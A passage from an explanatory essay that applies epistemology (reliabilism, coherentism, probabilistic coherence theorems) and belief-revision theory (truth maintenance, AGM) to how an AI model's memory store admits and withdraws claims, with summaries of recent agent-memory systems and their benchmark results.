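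| Claims received through the summarising agent | 425 of 500 | 85% |
| This author's claims about database moves | 1 of 1 | 100% |

A rule that requires a record of at least 80% would admit the claim if it used the author's record or the agent's, but refuse it if it used the wiki's. The wiki's 40% may be low because few projects change databases, rather than because its authors are careless.

Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, the problem's best-known proponents, say a solution must select types on principle, match sensible judgments about which beliefs are justified, and stay within the spirit of reliabilism. They found that every proposal failed at least one of these requirements and called the prospects "worse than bleak". Olsson replies that reliabilism is a definition of justification, not a method for deciding particular cases. That may rescue the definition, but it doesn't help with an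 admission rule, which must decide particular cases.

James Beebe's proposal is more useful here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it starts with all beliefs formed by the same information-processing procedure. The relevant type is the broadest subclass that contains the belief in question and can't be divided further into parts with different proportions of true beliefs. We should therefore divide the wiki's claims by author if authors differ in accuracy, but not by day of the week if the day makes no difference. Julien Dutant and Olsson object that this either fails to pick out one type or makes reliability equivalent to truth. The second problem can arise because a fine enough division will separate the true claims from the false ones.

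A designer runs out of data long before that point. One correct claim is poor evidence that an author is always right about database moves. A common statistical remedy is to combine the narrow record with a broader one. For example, the designer could apply the wiki's 70% accuracy by adding ten imaginary claims to each author's record, seven of them true. An author with one correct claim then scores 8/11, or about 73%, and the author with 38 out of 40 scores 45/50, or 90%. The more similar the wiki's authors are in accuracy, the more claims the designer should add, so that individual records count for less.

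Olsson's own proposal relies on the types that people naturally use. In experiments by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and colleagues, between 530 and 533 of 540 responses used the same mid-level word for an object, such as "dog" rather than "animal" or "labrador". Martin Jönsson later showed people clips of characters reaching conclusions and found that the viewers' descriptions of the processes converged similarly. These findings help explain ordinary judgments about justification, but the categories people find natural may not be the ones that best predict a wiki's errors.

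Others argue that the problem is not special to reliabilism. In later work that the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, Goldman gives the example of Henry, who watches Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots. Henry can conclude that her technique is reliable without being able to describe it. A designer can trust a source on the same basis, as long as whatever made it reliable has not changed. Matthew Frise adds that reliability varies over time, as it has for weather forecasts, so the designer must also decide how much of a source's past record to count.

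The generality problem troubles a designer at least as much as it does a believer, but a designer can make progress on it. Conee and Feldman want the one type that settles whether a belief is justified. A designer needs only a grouping that predicts well, and can compare groupings by testing them on claims that the assistant checks later. If the plausible groupings all lead to the same verdict, the designer doesn't need to choose between them. The groupings in the table lead to different verdicts, which is a good reason to defer the claim.

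### Clairvoyants and evil demons

BonJour's best-known objection concerns Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence for or against having it. Norman comes to believe that the President is in New York. The belief is true and comes from a reliable process, yet it seems unjustified, because from Norman's point of view it is no better than a hunch.

Some reliabilists accept that Norman is justified. Goldman later replied that people judge beliefs by a mental list of processes they have found reliable, and clairvoyance is not on it. Jack Lyons proposes that a belief formed without inference is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through learning and innate constraints, as eyesight did. Norman's power seems to have arrived from nowhere, so it fails this test.

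Norman's case should worry a designer much less. A designer who can compare Norman's reports with the President's schedule will soon have a good reason to use them, whatever Norman knows about himself. The comparison has to use outside evidence, because a source checked only against its own reports will always pass, a form of what philosophers call bootstrapping. Until the designer has checked a new source this way, they know no more about its reliability than Norman knows about the reliability of his clairvoyance.

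The software equivalent of Goldman's list is a list of approved sources, which can be wrong. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of another of his papers, Goldman calls a belief strongly justified if the process that produced it is reliable, and weakly justified if the believer's community merely regards that process as reliable. Someone who trusts astrology in a community that approves of it has only weak justification. The same may be true of an assistant that relies on an approved site whose maintainers left two years ago.

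The new evil demon problem reverses Norman's situation. It concerns people whose experiences are exactly like ours but come from a demon, so that nearly all their beliefs about the world around them are false. The processes that form their beliefs are unreliable, but they seem as justified as we are, since they have the same experiences and reason in the same way. One reply is that their perception is reliable by the standards of our world, though not of theirs. Another considers only how a process performs in normal conditions, which presumably exclude demons. Other philosophers say the victims are blameless but not justified.

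An engineer can easily build a small version of this case by giving the assistant a sandbox full of fabricated pages. The assistant runs the same code but reaches false conclusions. Whether it deserves blame hardly matters for admission, and the designer, who can see both the sandbox and the real project, can keep those conclusions out of the store. But designers have no such outside view of their own world, so if the data they use for checking are false, their records will be false too. A more ordinary risk is that a source scores 95% in testing and much less after deployment because its subjects or authors have changed. The reply about normal conditions helps little then, since the store has to work in whatever conditions arise.

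### Language models as sources

In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) argues that language models transmit reliable information without having reflective justification for it. Reflective justification requires access to the reasons that make a belief well founded. A mathematician who understands the proof of Pythagoras's theorem has it, while an engineer who uses the theorem on trust does not. For Hila, a model resembles the engineer because it passes on what people have already worked out. Its answers are therefore only as good as its training data, and it will reproduce any errors the data contain.

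In Goldman's terms, this makes a model a belief-dependent process, and its conditional reliability is imperfect. Hila notes that models also hallucinate, producing plausible but false statements, so a model can be wrong even when its training data were right.

Hila thinks the lack of reflective justification threatens human knowledge, because people who rely on models may stop working through the reasons themselves. A reliabilist would be less concerned about this lack when deciding whether to admit a claim. A thermometer has no reasons either, and people trust it because its readings are usually right. A designer needs a record of the model's past answers, divided by subject, which brings back the generality problem. However, the lack of access to reasons makes the first item on Goldman's list less useful. Hila warns that several explanations constructed after the fact can fit the same output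 equally well, so a convincing explanation may not show how the model reached its answer.

Hila's description fits a model that answers from training alone. The assistant can also query the database server, which gives it evidence about the project that was not in any model's training data. The store needs to label these answers differently from those based on training alone, because they come from an observation the assistant can repeat.

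Suppose the assistant queries another model about which database the project uses, and that model returns "PostgreSQL" without looking anything up. The assistant should store this as the model's report, with the date and the model's version, and rate it by the model's record on similar questions. The answer may come from the same old setup guide as the assistant's own note, and the model may be unable to identify the source.

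## The case for recording reasons and withdrawing what loses them

Every admission rule lets in some false claims, so a third position on admission is that a designer should worry less about keeping them out and more about being able to remove them later, along with any conclusions the agent drew from them. For example, if the assistant learns that the old setup guide is out of date, it should reconsider the PostgreSQL note and everything it concluded from that note.

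In 1979 Jon Doyle wrote a program that records the reasons for each belief and withdraws beliefs that lose their reasons. He called it a truth-maintenance system. His *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (1992) explains how it works and defends it against the philosophers Gilbert Harman and Peter Gärdenfors.

### How a truth-maintenance system works

The system works alongside another program that does the reasoning. It stores nodes, which usually stand for claims, and reasons, which record inferences. A node is IN if the system currently holds the claim and OUT if it does not. OUT means that no valid reason supports the claim, not that the claim is false.

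Each reason consists of the node it supports, a list of nodes that must be IN, and a list of nodes that must be OUT. If both lists are empty, the supported node is a premise. If the OUT list has an entry, the supported node is an assumption, which the system holds until something on that list comes IN. Every IN node must also have a non-circular chain of reasons supporting it. Two nodes whose only support is each other are therefore both OUT, however well they cohere.

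Suppose the assistant has inferred from the PostgreSQL note that it should run pg_dump as a backup before any risky change. Then it reads the page about MongoDB.

| Claim | Reason | Guide read | Page read | Conflict resolved | Page found wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The guide names PostgreSQL | Premise | IN | IN | IN | IN |
| The project has left PostgreSQL | None at first | OUT | OUT | IN | OUT |
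| The project uses PostgreSQL | Guide IN, "has left" OUT | IN | IN | OUT | IN |
| Back up with pg_dump | PostgreSQL IN | IN | IN | OUT | IN |
| The page reports a move | Premise, once read | OUT | IN | IN | IN |
| The page is mistaken | None at first | OUT | OUT | OUT | IN |
| The project uses MongoDB | Page IN, "mistaken" OUT | OUT | IN | IN | OUT |
| Contradiction | PostgreSQL and MongoDB both IN | OUT | IN | OUT | OUT |

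When the contradiction comes IN, a procedure called dependency-directed backtracking follows its reasons back to the assumptions behind it, here the PostgreSQL and MongoDB claims. The backtracker picks one assumption and defeats it by giving a new reason to a node on that assumption's OUT list. In the table it picks the PostgreSQL claim, so "the project has left PostgreSQL" comes IN, with the MongoDB claim as its reason. The PostgreSQL claim then goes OUT, and so does the backup procedure.

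The old reasons are still recorded, so when the assistant later finds that the page is mistaken, the MongoDB claim goes OUT and the PostgreSQL claim and the backup procedure go back IN without any new inference. If the backup procedure had a second reason, such as a maintainer's instruction, it would have stayed IN throughout.

The system contains no information about databases, so the reasoning program must flag the conflict between the two claims. The backtracker never removes premises, so if the assistant had stored both claims as premises, the contradiction would stay IN. Doyle complains that many descriptions wrongly credit the system with keeping beliefs consistent. A designer who wants the option of withdrawing web claims should store them as assumptions.

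Doyle's program holds one set of beliefs at a time, so the assistant has to choose a database before it can continue. Johan de Kleer's assumption-based version of 1986 avoids this. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, summarise it as labelling claims with sets of assumptions so that several contexts can coexist. Let A be "the guide is current" and B be "the page is right". The PostgreSQL claim and the backup procedure have the label {A}, the MongoDB claim has the label {B}, and the system records that A and B cannot both hold. The assistant can then plan under each assumption and compare the plans. But the number of possible combinations doubles with each new assumption, so twenty assumptions allow more than a million.

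### Minimal change without reasons

In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a theory of belief change, now known as AGM, that keeps no reasons. It represents what an agent believes as a set of sentences, often including everything that follows from them. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, describe its three operations. Expansion adds a claim and removes nothing, contraction removes a claim, and revision adds a claim while removing whatever conflicts with it. Revision combines the other two:

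revision by α = contraction by not-α, followed by expansion by α

To revise by "the project uses MongoDB", the assistant first gives up enough to stop implying that it doesn't, and then adds the claim.

The agent should give up as little as possible, but there is usually more than one way to do so. The assistant's store rules out MongoDB because it contains both "the project uses PostgreSQL" and "the project has only one database". Dropping either would stop it from ruling out MongoDB. In AGM, the agent chooses using an ordering called epistemic entrenchment, giving up less entrenched beliefs first.

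This ordering also determines whether the assistant keeps the backup procedure. Gärdenfors's example is whether we still believe that Oscar wears his hat once we stop believing that it is raining. In the database case, let p be "the project uses PostgreSQL" and b be "back up with pg_dump". After giving up p, the assistant keeps b only if "p or b" is more entrenched than "p or not b". The second sentence means "if pg_dump is the right tool, the project uses PostgreSQL", and an assistant that holds it more firmly than the first will drop the procedure along with p. The dependence that Doyle's program stores as a reason is implicit in the ordering.

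Someone still has to supply that ordering, and Almeida and Casals point out that AGM offers little guidance on how to get it from users or data. They also point out that exact revision is intractable in the worst case.

### Two ways to refuse a claim

AGM revision always accepts the new claim. If the assistant uses it to add the MongoDB claim, the assistant will believe the claim no matter who wrote the page, so the theory applies only after a separate step has admitted the claim. Logicians have proposed two ways to let revision itself reject a claim.

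In credibility-limited revision, whether the agent accepts a sentence depends on its content. The designer specifies which sentences are credible and could, for example, exclude any that contradict the project's configuration file. The agent revises its beliefs normally when given a credible sentence and otherwise leaves them unchanged. It therefore responds to a claim the same way whether it comes from a maintainer or a stranger.

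Aaron Hunter and Richard Booth's trust-sensitive revision depends on the source's competence. For each source, the agent sorts the possible situations into groups, trusting the source to tell the groups apart but not the situations within a group. Suppose the page's author can distinguish relational databases from document databases but mixes up products of the same type. The groups might be {PostgreSQL, MySQL} and {MongoDB, CouchDB}. When the author reports MongoDB, the assistant revises only by "MongoDB or CouchDB". It gives up PostgreSQL without concluding which document database replaced it. If the author could not distinguish any of the four, all four databases would form a single group and the report would change nothing.

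This is more precise than a single accuracy score because it captures what a source is competent to judge, but the agent needs to know the groups. Joseph Singleton and Booth extended the approach to several sources whose expertise is unknown, so the agent forms beliefs about the sources as well as the world.

### Foundations against coherence

Harman in 1986 and Gärdenfors in 1990 treated Doyle's program as an example of the "foundations" approach, which says an agent should hold a belief only while it has a satisfactory reason for it. They preferred the "coherence" approach, in which an agent keeps a belief as long as it fits with its other beliefs, regardless of how the agent acquired it. In AGM, coherence means little more than consistency and minimal change, although the name recalls coherentism in philosophy.

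One of their objections came from psychology experiments, in which people rarely remember why they hold a belief and often keep it after its original evidence has been discredited. Doyle replies that software does not need to imitate this, and that people may prefer a system that reasons differently from them.

Harman also held that people may keep a belief until they have a special reason to give it up. On this view, forgetting where the PostgreSQL note came from is not a reason to delete it. Doyle answers that a truth-maintenance system can follow the same policy by giving each belief an extra reason that holds until someone directly challenges the belief. The system is flexible enough to do this, but the policy is risky for an agent's memory, because the backup procedure would stay in memory after the PostgreSQL claim was withdrawn unless someone challenged the procedure itself.

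Gärdenfors's main objection to recording reasons was that "it is intellectually extremely costly to keep track of the sources of beliefs." He added that agents seldom have to withdraw a justification. Doyle replies that Gärdenfors never compared how much work the two approaches take. If no reason has an OUT list, updating takes time at most cubic in the number of beliefs involved. With OUT lists, updating takes exponential time in the worst case, but so does revision by a fixed entrenchment ordering.

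Gärdenfors also hoped to recover reasons from the entrenchment ordering, which would make separate records unnecessary. One proposed method counts α as a reason for β if giving up α means giving up β too. This method allows circles, in which α is a reason for β, β for γ, and γ for α. Doyle adds that if an ordering contained all the information in the reasons, updating it would take about as much work as keeping the reasons. *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* later proved that the two theories are mathematically equivalent.

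In practice, reasons are easier to record than an ordering of beliefs. An agent that has just inferred the backup procedure from the PostgreSQL note can record that inference in one line. Working out where the procedure belongs in an ordering of everything the agent believes is much harder.

### Do reasons fail often enough to matter?

Gärdenfors's claim that justifications are seldom withdrawn is doubtful for agents that publish software, though it may be true of people. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulates assistants that verify items such as software libraries and then publish them. A library might pass because a model it uses passed, and the model might have passed because its signing key was valid. Many sessions later, a user mentions that someone has revoked the key. The message does not name the library, and the assistant's memory still lists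 the library as having passed.

The Tether system adds one field to each stored verdict, listing the exact versions of other items on which the verdict depends. A language model fills in this field when it records the verdict, because the relevant documents are usually in view then. Before the agent reads a passing verdict, Tether follows the dependency links through the whole store. If anything upstream has failed, or if the store mentions a newer version of it, the agent sees the verdict as unsettled and can check again. Tether leaves the stored verdict unchanged.

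The table gives results for items that had become unsafe because of a failure upstream. The number of checks is an average over all items, where 1 means checking every item once.

| Memory | Unsafe items published | Checks per item |
|---|---|---|
| None; the agent checks everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Separate facts, no links | 61.9% | 0.27 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Separate facts, with all earlier passes withdrawn after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
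| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

Every record behind the 61.9% was true when the agent wrote it, so a stricter admission rule would not have helped. A-Mem did better mainly because its agent rechecked most items. In a variant of the test where the experimenters told agents to rely on memory, A-Mem's rate rose to 37% and Tether's to 12%.

Tether depends heavily on complete links. In the main test, the user stated each dependency in the same session as the verdict, and the model recorded nearly all of them. The unsafe share rose to 9.4% when the dependencies came in an earlier session and to 22.1% when they came later. Across these tests, the agent published 1 of 370 unsafe items whose chain of links was complete and 40 of 81 whose chain had a gap. A weaker model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, missed links as well as reported failures, and its agent published 30% of the unsafe items even in the main test. The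 worlds are synthetic and contain many upstream failures by design, so 61.9% is not an estimate of how often ordinary agents go wrong.

### Combining admission with repair

A designer can also record reasons and still be strict about admission. In MemTX, the system that Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, describe, an agent first writes a claim as a draft. The draft must pass four checks before other agents can rely on it:

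1. The writing agent's confidence is at least 0.6, or the source's authority is at least 0.9.
2. The claim's stated period of validity includes the present.
3. The claim survives any conflict with stored claims.
4. Nothing it derives from is awaiting withdrawal.

The third check keeps the claim from the source with more authority and refers ties between different sources to the user. The MongoDB claim would therefore be rejected if it conflicted with a note from the project's configuration, but the user would decide if the note came from an equally rated web page. If a rival claim entered the store after the agent began its work, the agent's draft fails whatever its authority. The authority scores are inputs, so somebody still has to judge the sources.

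When MemTX withdraws a belief, it also withdraws the beliefs derived from it and sets aside summaries for rebuilding. It cannot always reverse actions. If the assistant has shut down the PostgreSQL server and erased its data, correcting the memory will not restore the data. MemTX therefore blocks irreversible actions while relevant drafts are pending, and it logs any that an agent took based on a belief MemTX later withdrew.

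Li and colleagues compared MemTX with eight alternatives on 90 tasks involving corrupted or conflicting memories. MemTX had the highest success rate with four of the five models, between 81% and 96%. With the strongest model, GPT-5.5, MemTX scored 75.6% and the best alternative scored 77.8%, but the difference was not statistically significant. In 24 separate refund cases, MemTX was the only method that never led to a harmful irreversible action with any of the models.

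It failed badly when agents did not declare their sources. In one group of tests, an agent copied content from a private note into a shared summary and then acted on it. Every method failed in every case because the agent had not recorded the note as the summary's source.

Unstated changes cause similar trouble. If a team changes its destination, an old train recommendation becomes useless even though no message mentions the train. In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested their own reimplementation of MemTX on such cases. Its accuracy with three models was 30%, 62% and 27%, compared with 28%, 70% and 22% for a static baseline. Their own method, which has a language model look for later events that might have undermined a memory, scored 52%, 89% and 54%, but used about 2.3 times as many tokens as the lower-token methods.

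### Withdrawing a claim without deleting it

A claim that has lost its support may still be useful as history. If the project has moved, the assistant may still need the PostgreSQL note to read an old backup. Wang, Liu and colleagues' system, PACMI, therefore replaces IN and OUT with four states: active, needs verification, historical only and superseded. PACMI marks a replaced claim as superseded, a claim it supported as needing verification, and a decision based on that second claim as historical only.

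PACMI answered 99% of 300 questions correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative. A method that had a language model rewrite outdated memories in place answered only 42% of the questions about the past, because it had overwritten the answers.

The evidence that following dependencies helps is weaker here than in the Tether experiments. When Wang, Liu and colleagues switched that step off, errors rose from 3 to 11, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). Each case had only six old memories and the system usually retrieved five entries, so the model nearly always received the new evidence anyway. The experimenters also supplied the dependency links by hand, which avoids the part that proved hardest in the Tether experiments.

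### Can a language model do this unaided?

Instead of keeping records, a designer might just tell the model that a reason no longer holds. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested this on ten open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. In their simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. If B has both priority and the highest score, B is still the right answer after the experimenters withdraw B's priority.

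All the models answered the original question correctly. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change but only 46.7% when it should stay the same. They often dropped the conclusion even though another reason still supported it. In the database case, a model told that the setup guide is unreliable might drop the claim that the database is PostgreSQL, even though the configuration file also names it. Doyle's program would keep the claim if both reasons were on record.

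Having the models write a brief explanation first raised the 46.7% to 74.5%. In tests with five of the models, instructions to consider the remaining evidence added 8.6 percentage points on this task and an average of 3.2 across four tasks. Fine-tuning on this task added 44.5 points, but it improved results on the other three by only 2 to 6 points. Larger models may do better.

### Which claim to give up

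The assistant can use recorded reasons to work out what follows from withdrawing a claim, but they do not determine which claim to withdraw. In the database example, the backtracker could equally have defeated the MongoDB claim, because neither assumption depends on the other. Doyle and Wellman criticise the standard techniques for making such choices arbitrarily. Xiong and colleagues also note that a record of where a statement came from does not guarantee that the statement is true.

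Doyle lists several grounds for preferring one belief to another. The preferred belief may be more specific, more probable, more recent or longer established, or it may come from a higher authority. These grounds often cover only some of the beliefs in question, and they can conflict, as they do here because the PostgreSQL note is longer established but the MongoDB claim is more recent.

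## Whether agreement among claims shows that they are true

Suppose the assistant finds a second web page that reports the same move to MongoDB. It has no information about either author, but two reports seem to be better evidence than one. How much better they are depends on whether the second author copied the first, and on how strong each report would be as evidence on its own.

### Lewis and BonJour on agreeing witnesses

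In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis imagined several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. One report may support the story only slightly. But a false witness could have told any of many stories, so several false witnesses are unlikely to tell the same one. Agreement can therefore make a story highly probable even if it was improbable at first.

Lewis set two conditions for agreement among witnesses to count as evidence. The witnesses must be independent, because otherwise liars could make a story credible by agreeing on it beforehand. Each report must also have some credibility of its own, however little.

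BonJour agreed that the witnesses must be independent, but held that "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He argued that if enough independent witnesses agree, the only available explanation is that they are telling the truth. His coherentism depended on this argument, since he wanted coherence to justify beliefs that have no credibility apart from it. If he is right, an assistant could build a sound store of claims from sources that nobody has any reason to trust, provided that the sources are independent and enough of them agree.

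### Why worthless reports stay worthless

Let A be the claim that the project has moved to MongoDB, and let E₁ and E₂ be the two pages' reports of it. BonJour's view needs three conditions to hold together:

- **Conditional Independence:** P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A), and P(E₂ | E₁, not-A) = P(E₂ | not-A). Given the truth about the move, the first report makes the second no more or less likely.
- **Nonfoundationalism:** P(A | E₁) = P(A), and P(A | E₂) = P(A). Neither report changes the probability of a move by itself.
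- **Coherence Justification:** P(A | E₁, E₂) > P(A). The two reports together raise it.

Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, proved that the first two conditions rule out the third. Michael Huemer had proved a simpler version in 1997. If all the probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, the odds form of Bayes' rule gives a short proof for two reports of the same claim:

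1. The odds of A after E₁ are the prior odds multiplied by P(E₁ | A) / P(E₁ | not-A). By Nonfoundationalism the odds have not changed, so this likelihood ratio is 1. The ratio for E₂ is also 1.
2. By Conditional Independence, the likelihood ratio for both reports is the product of the separate ratios, 1 × 1 = 1.
3. The odds after both reports therefore equal the prior odds. A thousand such reports have a ratio of 1¹⁰⁰⁰, which is still 1.

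Olsson's version also covers reports of different claims. Suppose one witness reports that a suspect has a gun and another reports that he is a professional criminal. The claims fit together well, but if neither report is evidence for its claim on its own, the two together do not raise the probability that both claims are true.

Two reports can satisfy Conditional Independence and still be evidence about each other. If both sources are at all reliable, the first report makes the second more likely to agree, because both sources respond to the same fact.

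### What a second source adds

In the earlier example, the prior probability of a move was 0.05, and a report from a source that was right nine times in ten raised it to 0.32. The same calculation works for several sources.

| What the assistant has read | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a move |
|---|---|---|
| One report from a source right 9 times in 10 | 9 | 0.32 |
| Two independent reports from such sources | 81 | 0.81 |
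| Three independent reports from such sources | 729 | 0.97 |
| One report and a copy of it | 9 | 0.32 |
| One report and another from a page that copies half the time | 15.5 | 0.45 |
| Two independent sources, one reporting a move and one denying it | 1 | 0.05 |
| Any number of reports from sources that flip a coin | 1 | 0.05 |

A copy repeats the original whether or not the original is true, so its ratio is 1. The page in the fifth row copies the first page half the time and otherwise reports an independent check. Once the first page has reported a move, this page will also report it in 95% of the cases where the move happened and 55% of the cases where it did not, a ratio of about 1.7. Olsson observes that partial dependence weakens the effect of agreement without removing it.

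Lewis was right that agreement among many weak sources can make a claim probable. If each source is right only 55 times in 100, two independent reports raise the probability of a claim from 0.05 to 0.07, but fifteen raise it above one half and thirty raise it to 0.96. But an assistant will seldom find thirty independent pages about one project's database. It also cannot infer the probability from agreement alone, since two reports that agree perfectly may leave it at 0.07 or 0.81, depending on how reliable the sources are.

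His point about the many possible false stories matters too. If sources' errors are spread over five databases, which gives the earlier ratio of 45, two independent reports raise the probability to 0.99. If people who get a project's database wrong usually name MongoDB, the second report adds much less support.

### Putting a number on coherence

Claims in a store often support one another without being identical. Lewis called a set of claims congruent if each becomes more probable when the others are assumed. Olsson uses the example of a murder suspect to show that congruent claims can still fit together poorly. In the suspect's town, all and only the students like to party, and all and only the people in their eighties watch birds. The claims that the suspect is a student, likes to party, is in their eighties and watches birds are congruent, because each follows from another in the set,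 even though very few people in the town are both students and in their eighties. Similarly, if a store mixed notes from before and after a change of database, the notes from each period might support one another but fit poorly with those from the other.

Later philosophers have tried to measure coherence by degree. The overlap measure, which Olsson and David Glass proposed separately, is

C₁(A, B) = P(A and B) / P(A or B)

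It runs from 0, when the claims cannot both be true, to 1, when they are true in exactly the same cases. Tomoji Shogenji's measure is

C₂(A, B) = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

The Shogenji score equals 1 when two claims are unrelated and rises as each makes the other more likely. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 projects use PostgreSQL, and that 100 of those 300 run pg_dump every night, while no other projects do. The claims that a project uses PostgreSQL and that it runs pg_dump every night then have an overlap of 100/300, or 0.33, and a Shogenji score of 0.1/(0.3 × 0.1), or 3.3. Learning that a project runs pg_dump every night makes it 3.3 times as likely that the project uses PostgreSQL.

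The measures score identical reports differently. Overlap gives them a score of 1, whatever they report. Shogenji's measure gives two reports of a claim A a score of 1/P(A), so agreement on a less probable claim scores higher. Olsson suggests that overlap measures how far claims agree, and Shogenji's measure how striking the agreement is.

Overlap can be higher for weaker evidence when the number of sources varies. Suppose two people report that a die came up one. In a second case, 99 people report a one and another person reports "one or two". The overlap is 1 in the first case and only 0.5 in the second, although the second is much better evidence of a one.

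Branden Fitelson's measure averages how much subsets of the claims support one another. Such measures quickly become laborious to calculate, since ten claims already allow 57,002 ordered pairs of non-overlapping groups. Bovens and Hartmann's *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* instead defines coherence by its effect, as the property that raises confidence when independent and partly reliable sources supply the claims. Philosophers have not agreed on any one measure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, researchers have adapted several to score whether the keywords a program extracts from a text belong to one topic.

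### More coherent but less probable

Whichever measure of coherence is best, coherentists would like sets of claims that score higher on it to be more likely to be true. Philosophers call such a measure truth conducive. In 1994 Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that coherence is not truth conducive. A standard example from computer science illustrates their argument. Jane reports that Tweety is a bird, and Carl reports that Tweety cannot fly. These claims fit together badly, because most birds fly. Then Rick reports that Tweety is a penguin, which explains how both can be true. The three claims are more coherent than the first two, but they are less likely to all be true, because the third might be false even if the first two are true.

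This argument compares the claims as if nobody had reported them. If that were the right comparison, every explanation an assistant added to its store would make the store as a whole less likely to be true. But the principle of total evidence requires using everything relevant that one knows, including the fact that Rick made his report. The right comparison is therefore between the probability of the first two claims given two reports and the probability of all three given three reports. Luc Bovens and Olsson showed in 2002 that the larger set can then be more probable.

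For example, suppose Tweety is one of 1,000 animals. Ten are flightless birds, nine of them penguins, and 400 are birds that can fly. Of the 590 that are not birds, 100 can fly and 490 cannot. The sources are independent, and each is right nine times in ten.

| Claims | Probability before any reports | Probability after a report of each claim |
|---|---|---|
| Bird, cannot fly | 0.010 | 0.09 |
| Bird, cannot fly, penguin | 0.009 | 0.44 |

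If Tweety is really a sparrow, only Carl has to be wrong in the first case, but both Carl and Rick have to be wrong in the second. Rick's report adds a claim that could be false, but it also supports the other two.

### Two impossibility theorems

Considering the total evidence answers Klein and Warfield's objection, but it does not prove that more coherence always makes claims more probable. Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in 2003 that no probabilistic measure of coherence can guarantee this, even when the sources are independent, equally reliable and each somewhat credible on its own.

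Take three claims, each reported by a different source. Let x be P(report if false) / P(report if true), so that a smaller x means a better source, and let aᵢ be the prior probability that exactly i of the claims are false. Each false claim requires another mistaken report, which multiplies the weight of that possibility by x. The probability that all three claims are true, given the reports, is therefore

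a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³)

Now compare two sets of claims.

| | a₀ | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | All true, if x = 0.2 | All true, if x = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.735 | 0.148 |
| Second set | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.607 | 0.155 |

A source that is right five times in six has an x of 0.2, and one that is right five times in nine has an x of 0.8. With good sources, the first set is more likely to be true, because it can be false only if two sources have erred, while the second can be false if just one has. With poor sources, two errors are not unusual, and the second set is slightly more likely to be true because it is most often false in the way that requires three errors. The two sets are equally likely to be true at x = 0.5.

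A measure that depends only on the probabilities of the claims gives each set a fixed score, regardless of the sources. Whichever set it ranks higher will be the less probable one at some level of reliability. Both sets had the same prior probability of being entirely true, 0.1, so a difference in prior probability cannot explain the reversal.

Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, compare the theorem to Kenneth Arrow's result that no method of ranking social choices satisfies a few reasonable conditions. They prefer to respond by denying that we can always rank two sets by coherence. Olsson (2005) points out in *The Impossibility of Coherence* that a measure could instead give problematic pairs the same score, though equally coherent sets would then differ in probability.

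The reversal does not arise for a single new claim. Bovens and Hartmann prove that if coherence is defined as the claim's probability given one's background beliefs, which is the prior in the odds formula, then a claim that fits better always deserves more confidence, for a source of given reliability. An assistant that takes its stored notes for granted can therefore use fit to judge the MongoDB page. The reversal matters when the notes are themselves uncertain reports and the assistant is choosing between whole sets of them.

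Olsson's theorem needs only two sources and one claim. Each source is either fully reliable, with probability r, or completely unreliable, in which case it reports the claim with probability h whether or not the claim is true. The claim's prior probability is also h. Once both sources have reported the claim, its probability is

(h + r(1 − h))² / (h + r²(1 − h))

| Prior probability of the claim (h) | After two reports, if r = 0.1 | After two reports, if r = 0.5 |
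|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

When r is 0.5, the initially less likely claim ends up more likely. Two unreliable sources would rarely both report such an improbable claim, so their agreement is strong evidence that at least one of them is reliable. When r is 0.1, this effect is too weak to make up for the lower prior. Any coherence measure for two identical claims can depend only on h, so it must either ignore h, as the overlap measure does, or rank some pairs wrongly for some value of r. Olsson proves that this holds in general.

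### Changing the conditions

Huemer later withdrew his objection to coherentism, although he still finds the theory implausible. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* (2011), he argues that a coherentist can accept a weaker form of independence. Given the first report, the second need only be more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, a condition that a copied report still fails.

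Suppose each page reports a move in 10% of cases, whether or not there was one. When there was no move, the pages err independently, so both report one in only 1% of cases. When there was a move, either both report it or neither does, so both report it in 10% of cases. Each report alone has a likelihood ratio of 1, but the two together have a ratio of 0.10/0.01, or 10, and raise the probability of a move from 0.05 to 0.34. Agreement can therefore make a claim more credible even when neither report does so alone, as BonJour thought.

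Strangely, though, silence from both pages now makes it slightly more likely that there was a move, because neither page reports a move in 90% of the cases where there was one and 81% of the cases where there was not. Huemer shows that silence always has this effect if Nonfoundationalism is combined with his weaker independence condition. He therefore revises Nonfoundationalism as well, requiring only that a report leave the probability unchanged when the other witness does not make the same report.

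The revised conditions are consistent. But if the assistant has read only the first page, the probability of a move is an average of a higher value, if the second page agrees, and the original value, if it does not. This average is above the original, so the first report already supports the claim before the assistant knows whether the second page agrees, which is the result Lewis wanted.

One of Huemer's further objections to the impossibility theorems is that they wrongly assume coherence depends on content alone, since two witnesses who each make a claim support it better than one witness who makes it twice. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that giving up this assumption would mean abandoning one of coherentism's clearest ideas. An AI designer could give it up more easily, because a store with good provenance records can distinguish two sources from one, though the resulting rule would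 depend partly on sources.

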